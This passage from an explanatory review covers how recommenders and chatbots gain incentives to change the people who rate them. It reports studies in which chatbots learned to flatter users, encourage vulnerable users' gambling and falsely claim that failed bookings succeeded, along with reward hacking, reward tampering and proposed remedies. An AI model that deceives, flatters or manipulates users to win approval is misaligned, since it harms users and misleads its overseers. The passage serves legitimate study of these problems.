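Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each one moves on before it can benefit from changes it has made. In the video example, the recommender that shows quarrels on the first day gets a different user on the second, and another recommender gets the user who now likes quarrels. The recommender that changed the user's taste therefore gains no advantage when the outer loop selects among recommenders. In both small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

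It did not work in a simulated news service, where showing a type of user an article on some topic always made that type more interested in the topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Accuracy alone does not explain the extra change. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained with population-based training caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

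Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, later repeated the simulation and found that context swapping slowed the change in interests at first but led to more change by the end. Swapping gave each recommender more varied data, which made it more accurate, and accurate recommenders repeatedly show people the same topics. They also point out that each recommender eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

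### Predicting and penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method instead tries to predict, before a platform switches to a new recommender, how that recommender would change its users. A platform has records of the slates it showed, which are lists of items, and of what users chose from them, but it has no record of their preferences. The method infers those in four steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and estimates the user's next preferences as a set of probabilities.
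2. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns those preferences and the next slate into a probability for each item. The better an item matches the preferences, the likelier the user is to choose it.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the items users really chose get high probabilities.
4. To test a new recommender, the system lets it produce a slate, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

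Predicting how a user's tastes would change does not establish whether the change would be bad. Carroll and colleagues instead choose two references that they consider safe and penalise the recommender for shifting tastes away from them. One is the user's initial tastes. The other is the user's "natural" shift, meaning the tastes they would develop if the recommender picked items at random. Ideally, the natural shift would be based on people who could see all the content and choose freely, but nobody has data on such people.

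Let r(x, u) be the engagement that item x brings from a user with taste u. The distance from a safe course of tastes is

D = Σₜ E[r(xₜ, uₜ) − r(xₜ, uₜ safe)]

where xₜ is the item the user chooses under the new recommender and uₜ is the taste the user has by then. The distance is large if users engage with items that would have left them cold had their tastes followed the safe course. Subtracting one third of each of the two distances from engagement leaves one third of a simple sum: engagement judged by current tastes, plus engagement judged by initial tastes, plus engagement judged by natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues trained on this sum.

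In the two-day example, a random recommender shows a quarrel on the first day half the time, so the natural taste on the second day gives average click rates of 65% for quarrels and 45% for cookery.

| Plan | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery twice | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| Quarrels twice | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 3.15 |

The sum is higher for cookery only because of the initial tastes. Both plans score the same under the natural tastes, because a random feed also makes people like quarrels.

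Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could check the inferred preferences against the true ones only in simulation. They represented each taste as a direction on a circle. Users started near 130° and became more predictable near 80° and 270°, which let a recommender score higher there. The network learned from 7,500 records of ten choices each. The table shows total scores for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

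| How engagement is judged | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users towards a single point on the circle, and what they ended up choosing was worthless when judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept tastes much closer to both references but lost about 30% of its engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a platform that depends on engagement may disagree. The sum is also a weak measure of success, because the penalised recommenders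 were trained on it.

A real platform would have to train its recommender against a learned model of its users, not the users themselves. When trained this way, the penalised recommender still reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The model ranked the two correctly but scored the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than twice its true sum. It also estimated that this recommender's items were worth 1.48 under natural tastes, when the true figure was −1.83. A designer who relied on the model would therefore have underestimated the harm most for the unpenalised recommender, which was the more harmful of the two. The method also needs a roughly correct choice model, although the predictions held up well when Carroll and colleagues deliberately used one that was somewhat wrong.

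Enough clicks can outweigh a penalty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes fixed limits instead. One caps how far a system may move a person's preferences over a set period, compared with where a baseline policy would have left them. The other caps the change in any single step. In the video example, a per-step limit of 10 percentage points would prevent the sudden jump from 40% to 90%, and the overall limit would stop the recommender from getting there gradually. But changing tastes still raises the recommender's score, so maximizing that score favors changing them as much as the limits allow.

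### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the incentive itself. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political views are an example, because few people would want a company to rank them and a system that tried to change them could do a lot of damage. The designer marks the delicate parts and rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through them.

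In the example, the user's taste is delicate. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the taste on each day, A₁ and A₂ the videos, and c(a, z) the chance that a user with taste z clicks on video a. The total is

U = c(A₁, Z₁) + c(A₂, Z₂)

The first video affects U along two routes. One goes straight to the first day's click. The other goes through Z₂ to the second day's click, and this is the route to cut. To cut it, compare video a with some default video ā, but let only the direct route carry the difference. Z₂ keeps the value it would have had after the default, written Z₂(ā). The effect of choosing a is then

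[c(a, Z₁) + c(A₂, Z₂(ā))] − [c(ā, Z₁) + c(A₂, Z₂(ā))]

The second bracket is the same whichever video the agent picks, so it can be dropped. What remains is the path-specific objective:

c(a, Z₁) + c(A₂, Z₂(ā))

Suppose the default is cookery, so Z₂(ā) is the original taste, and on the second day the recommender shows whatever that taste favours, which is cookery. Showing cookery first scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while showing a quarrel first scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The recommender chooses cookery because the quarrel video no longer gets credit for the taste it creates. If the default were a quarrel, the second term would be 0.9 for both videos and cookery would still score higher, by 1.5 to 1.3.

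A recommender that considered only today's click would make the same choice, but the two objectives differ when an action has later effects that the designer wants. Suppose the app also has a long cooking lesson, which gets a click 50% of the time but always brings the user back the next day. An ordinary cookery video gets a click 60% of the time, and the user returns 70% of the time. Neither changes the user's taste. A recommender that considers only today's click picks the ordinary video. Under the path-specific objective, the ordinary video scores 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.02 and the lesson scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.10, so the recommender picks the lesson. It can plan to increase the user's loyalty because the designer did not mark loyalty as delicate.

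The difficult part is finding Z₂(ā), the taste the user would have had under ā. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how tastes usually develop, or freezing the taste at its present value. Over several steps, even a perfect randomised experiment could not measure the objective, because it combines a user who came back after being influenced by the first video with the taste that user would have had without it. Nobody can observe both together, so designers have to compute the objective in a simulation or make further assumptions.

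Farquhar and colleagues first tried the objective in a small simulated world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and a short cut earns 10, but a person is standing on the short cut, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent that treats the person's position as delicate, and so plans as if they will stay put, takes the long route. If this second agent makes a random move 10% of the time, however, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then deliberately takes the short cut. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, though it also leaves the agent with no reason to help the person out of the river.

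They then used the objective in the outer loop of the simulated news service, treating users' interests, but not their loyalty, as the delicate state. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the natural interests reduced the drift in users' interests, and the simulated trusted policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted, and did so to some extent even when the recommender chose articles at random.

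### No reason to change people, or a reason not to

That drift remains because the recommender has no incentive to change users' tastes but also no incentive to leave them unchanged. The path-specific objective does not depend on the user's real taste on the second day. If the user starts out clicking on 65% of quarrels and 60% of cookery videos, a quarrel scores 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30 and a cookery video scores 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25. The recommender shows the quarrel because the user likes it slightly more today. The user's taste for quarrels then rises to 90%, although this rise adds nothing to the recommender's score.

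A penalty of more than 0.05 for changing the taste would have prevented it. But a penalty measured from initial tastes brings back the interference seen in the sushi restaurant. If a friend gets the user interested in gardening, the penalty rewards the recommender for steering them back to cookery. Krueger and colleagues often prefer indifference for this reason. People change their minds after hearing good arguments, and a recommender should not resist that. Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts are a compromise that allows some change but still rewards the recommender for keeping people on a predicted course.

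Indifference is safe only if the delicate thing is also stable. Farquhar and colleagues call something stable if actions that do not aim at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people constantly resist attempts to persuade them, but they know of no general way to prove stability. Their simulated users were unstable by design, because seeing any content made them like that content more. Real users can be unstable in a similar way if the content that interests them most also happens to radicalise them.

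### Whose tastes should count

Both remedies compare the user with an earlier or imagined version of themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines eight possible objectives for a person whose preferences can change, and finds faults in all of them. Five are easy to compute for the two-day example if we assume the user's taste would have stayed the same without the app.

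| Which taste judges the videos | Cookery twice | Quarrels twice | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taste on the day | 1.2 | 1.3 | Often rewards changing people |
| The final taste, applied to both days | 1.2 | 1.8 | Ignores what the person wanted before |
| The initial taste | 1.2 | 0.8 | Can lock people into old preferences |
| The taste they would have had without the system | 1.2 | 0.8 | Gives up on helping people improve on it |
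| The taste on day 1, counting only day 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Misses later harm |

A system that scores outcomes by people's initial or natural tastes may still influence them. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences pushes him to become and remain a poet, which changes his preferences. By his new preferences, every further step is worth −10.

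Short horizons have a similar weakness. A recommender that considers only immediate clicks will choose clickbait, even though it later loses users' trust. One with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait, which, according to Carroll and colleagues, was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives the recommender time to persuade users gradually and benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

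The other three objectives are no better. One lets a designer pick the "correct" preferences, which moves the problem to the designer. Another allows only policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. The last allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction, as judged by every possible version of the person. In many of the paper's examples, the last two objectives allow only inaction. The last one's strictness also depends on counting all versions of the person equally, including one that only manipulation could produce.

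### What engagement-ranked feeds do to people

Experiments on real platforms can show whether feeds change people, but rarely whether the change improved the algorithm's score. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten posts in 806 users' Twitter feeds with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The posts ranked by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24). Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection, and did not prefer the political posts it picked. Clicks were therefore a poor proxy for what users said they wanted, but a comparison at a single moment cannot show whether their tastes changed.

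Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching had no measurable effect on which party they identified with or how they felt about the two parties. This is consistent with some political attitudes being stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense and others not.

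Switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect, as people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept roughly the same views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed. After seven weeks, people who had been switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also differ in how easily they are influenced.

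The recommender's own learning is also part of the feedback loop. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a week-long campaign from 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost ended for each user once one such video had appeared in their feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, those eligible for the boost increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

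Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos and so had little data on whether they liked them. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. On this account, the users' tastes had not changed, and the recommender had only learned what they were. The result is still a warning for anyone who adds a well-meant message to an engagement-ranked feed, because responses to the message become training data and the objective determines how the recommender uses them.

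Rewarding engagement and personalising rankings may be most harmful in combination. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models how users' clicks change a ranking, which then changes what they click on next. In a controlled experiment, rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation and led participants to read more ideologically extreme content.

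### Ranking by something other than engagement

One alternative is to ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts they had collected by how much each user said they valued them. This made the feed less angry, partisan and hostile, but it may also have shown users more posts that agreed with their politics. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange news feeds themselves. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising order even less than random feeds did. Asking people seemed to widen the range of views they would see here, though 30% of those interviewed were political independents, who may be more open to both sides. Stated preferences can also be influenced, so a system rewarded on them can gain by changing what people say they want, as can a chatbot trained on its users' ratings.

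Another option is to score the posts themselves instead of the user's reaction to them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five groups each got a different ranking method, and a sixth kept the platforms' own. One method used a language classifier to move posts up for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and down for insults or moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. A fixed classifier gives a post the same score whatever the reader likes, so changing the reader's tastes would not raise it. However, these methods still started from posts that each platform's own algorithm had selected.

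Across the five methods, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues equate this with undoing about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so any loss of engagement was small. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the group that got extra news and in one that saw posts contradicting political stereotypes.

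The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones, so a platform that adopted these methods might produce larger effects. It would also be deliberately changing its users' political attitudes. The designers chose the methods largely because they expected them to reduce hostility. Although the algorithm has no incentive to influence people, whether its designers should do so remains an open question.

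## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings can raise its score by giving better answers or by pleasing its users. Sycophancy means pleasing them at the expense of accuracy, for example by flattering them or agreeing with their mistakes. A sycophantic chatbot influences the judgement its score depends on, as does a recommender that creates a taste for quarrels. It can do so within a single reply, so the incentive exists even if training rewards only the rating of that reply.

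OpenAI released such a chatbot by mistake on Thursday 24 April 2025, when it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

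### How the update tipped the balance

In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

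OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them. An example with invented numbers shows how that can go wrong. A user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. On the primary signal, a frank answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. On a second signal that favours agreeable answers, the frank one scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If one change gives the second signal 20% of the total weight, the frank answer still scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If another change adds a further 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Either change would pass a test on its own, because the flattering answer scores higher only when the second signal has more than a third of the total weight.

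### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update, but the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up data that OpenAI had just added to training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups.

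Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned an opt-in early-testing phase for users and promised to announce even small updates.

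Most of these changes make a bad proxy easier to detect but do not alter it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, went further, blaming too much attention to short-term feedback and promising to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI still described the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### What a thumbs-up measures

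People usually rate a reply right after reading it, before acting on it. If a chatbot calls a weak business plan brilliant, the user gives the thumbs-up long before the business fails. In a causal influence diagram, one path runs from the reply through the user's view of their own situation to the rating. The chatbot therefore has an instrumental incentive to make the user see their situation favorably, whether or not it is good.

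*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked for this pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that users of the company's chatbot, Claude, had rated. An automated classifier flagged conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed their moral judgements or personal decisions over to the chatbot. All three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements in ways that did not fit their own values, and these conversations often included expressions of regret. Users therefore gave below-average ratings when they had noticed the harm, but some harm they had not noticed was rated above average.

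This evidence is observational. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality.

More flattery does not always earn more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot and some with one instructed to be more sycophantic. People rated the sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This result may not hold for more personal topics, such as relationships and health, where Sharma and colleagues found most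 of the risk. The small average effect could also hide a minority who do reward flattery, and a chatbot that can recognise those people could gain approval by flattering only them.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users in four settings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

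| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket or a table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
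| Political questions | Reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations with another language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. Training made replies like those with thumbs-ups more likely and replies like those with thumbs-downs less likely, and the next round began with the updated chatbot. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

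At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users into a vulnerable group, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and a group that rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

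Invented ratings show why such a small share is enough:

| Policy | Rating from the vulnerable 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for the vulnerable only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

If the chatbot couldn't distinguish vulnerable users from others, encouragement would raise average satisfaction only if at least about 55% of users were vulnerable. Once it can, encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average however few of them there are. The gain is only 0.1 points, so a developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice it.

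The chatbot learned to identify gullible users without being told who they were. In one variant, half of the users were vulnerable, and the chatbot learned to use the only clue, which was that they preferred red to blue. In another, all users began with the same kinds of message, so the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which ones were vulnerable. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

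Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can take advantage only of weaknesses that many raters share. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about the person rating it. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

All the ratings in this experiment came from language models, which Williams and colleagues had prompted to respond this way. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful advice always had a pleasant experience at first. The results therefore show how training on such ratings affects a chatbot, but not how many real people would give them.

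### Safety data and vetoes

Mixing ordinary safety training into every round did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer who added safety data could see better scores from a chatbot that still encouraged gamblers. Even without the added safety data, the tests were weak at detecting the problem, because training on user feedback often left sycophancy and toxicity scores about the same. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

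Williams and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, vetoes removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

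In booking help, the veto made the behaviour subtler. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it still had an incentive to avoid bad ratings, so it tried to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge allowed this, even though it had been told that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. A traveller given a false confirmation finds out at the airport, but one who decides to stay at home may never learn that the booking failed.

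Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have reliably exposed the problem. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot think in a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A shorter optimisation horizon would not have helped in the therapy conversations, because each already consisted of a single reply.

### Loops that need no training

A model can also exploit its evaluator without further training. Suppose an assistant writes a post, receives its engagement figures and then writes another. Its input now includes the earlier posts and their figures, so each attempt can move closer to whatever scored well. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when the score improves but the quality does not.

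Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated this with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, commented on an essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and another copy, the author, revised the essay in response. The two copies repeated this five times. Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people to score the essays independently, with three people for each version, and gave them the same written criteria as both copies. The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays for each model.

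With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers scored the original essays similarly. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high level, while the human scores fell at the end. Only the scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising from both. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one revision or fell in the later ones. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human readers saw some improvement in its later drafts.

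The inflated scores depended on the shared history. Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to those of the human readers. The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was clear when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, even just one, but was not statistically significant when they could see different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the criteria in the same way. With so few essays, the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that different histories prevent the problem. But it is easy to have each draft scored by a judge that has not seen the others.

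This kind of loop can also cause side effects. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment, by a group led by a different Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers and the tweets became more toxic.

### Rating after the consequences

If immediate ratings reward false hopes, one remedy is to ask for the rating later. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. Their training procedure has four steps:

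1. A simulated customer asks a shopping chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's needs.
4. The rater compares two such episodes with this information in hand, and the chatbot trains on the rater's preferences.

The difference lies in whose expectations determine the rating. Let U be the true value of the outcome to the customer. Then, roughly,

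immediate rating = E[U, given what the customer believes after the chat]

hindsight rating = E[U, given what the simulator produces]

The chatbot can influence the customer's beliefs but not the simulator's, as long as the simulator works from the product data and never sees the chatbot's claims.

Liang and colleagues set U at 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks a feature the customer requires. If the product is suitable, U is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest television is 8K, the customer buys it, expecting a value of 1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and the value is 0. The lie therefore gets a higher immediate rating than the truth, but a lower rating in hindsight (−1 against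 0), because the television isn't 8K. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. If it wrongly reported 8K resolution 10% of the time, the lie's hindsight rating would average −0.8, which is still below 0.

In simulation, training on immediate ratings lowered the true value to −0.71 for one model, while training with hindsight raised it to 0.18. Training with hindsight still gave 0.12 when the small chatbot model also served as the simulator. Liang and colleagues then tested a different pair of trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

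| Chatbot trained on | Rating before | Rating after | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so training with hindsight barely reduced immediate satisfaction, and an A/B test based on thumbs-ups would hardly have distinguished them. However, people only tested the finished chatbots, and the training ratings all came from a language model. Hindsight training had little effect on a separate test of how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences. The score was 0.67 after hindsight training, 0.70 after training on immediate ratings and 0.69 before either.

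The rater also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the part they miss can change the comparison between two episodes by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 when the rater sees no further steps and less than 0.1 after 50. A television's resolution is obvious as soon as someone switches it on, but the harm from smoking takes decades. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, users gave some of their ratings after they had acted, and the chatbot still learned to push them, because the early consequences were pleasant.

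If the chatbot had changed what the customer wanted, even a long simulation would not settle whose values should count. Recommender systems face the same problem. Rewarding outcomes also gives a system an incentive to find unexpected ways of producing them, which is an argument for approving an agent's individual steps instead.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Some newer models show little sycophancy in short tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a prompting method for ethical reasoning, reports rates at or near zero in brief checks on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It interprets these rates as a sign that the checks have become too easy.

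Longer conversations give a very different result. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was confidently wrong, never gave in, and answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 conversations began with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights weigh the cars waiting at them, and half with a question that assumed a stereotype. A tested model counted as having given in once it stated the user's claim as generally true.

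| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include some cases (2–8%) in which the model never gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results may be biased, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but those who do may include the people most attached to a false belief, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with a model weakening its position. Tang and colleagues also analysed replies in which a model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50–89% of these, the reasoning still contained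 the correct answer, so the model had not simply lost track of the facts.

These results don't show how much of the sycophancy comes from training on human approval. Tang and colleagues compared three versions of a small open model to study the effect of later training, but the version without that training mostly repeated itself instead of engaging with the user, so the comparison was uninformative.

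Sycophancy is still widespread, but it does not seem to be growing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every one gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. In the experiment itself, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after they talked to the ordinary chatbot, apparently because it also gave them useful information. This convergence almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push such people further apart.

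Human feedback remains central to training chatbots, according to Sharma and colleagues, although developers now also use artificial examples based on written principles. Developers usually use people's ratings to train a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer and supplies the reward for training the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite replies that could undermine a user's own judgement, they generated up to 32 replies and kept the one the model scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not much change how likely the selected reply was to be harmful in this way. The preference model lacked the bias found in users' thumbs-ups, but did not correct for it. Sharma and colleagues propose training signals that account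 for how people fare over the longer term, and chatbots that occasionally check whether their help still serves what the user values.

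## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval (MONA)

An agent that works in many steps can use an early step to change how its later steps are scored. One way to do this is reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward, such as by editing the reward program or influencing the people who update it. Earlier remedies included having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function and collecting ratings for actions other than the ones it took.

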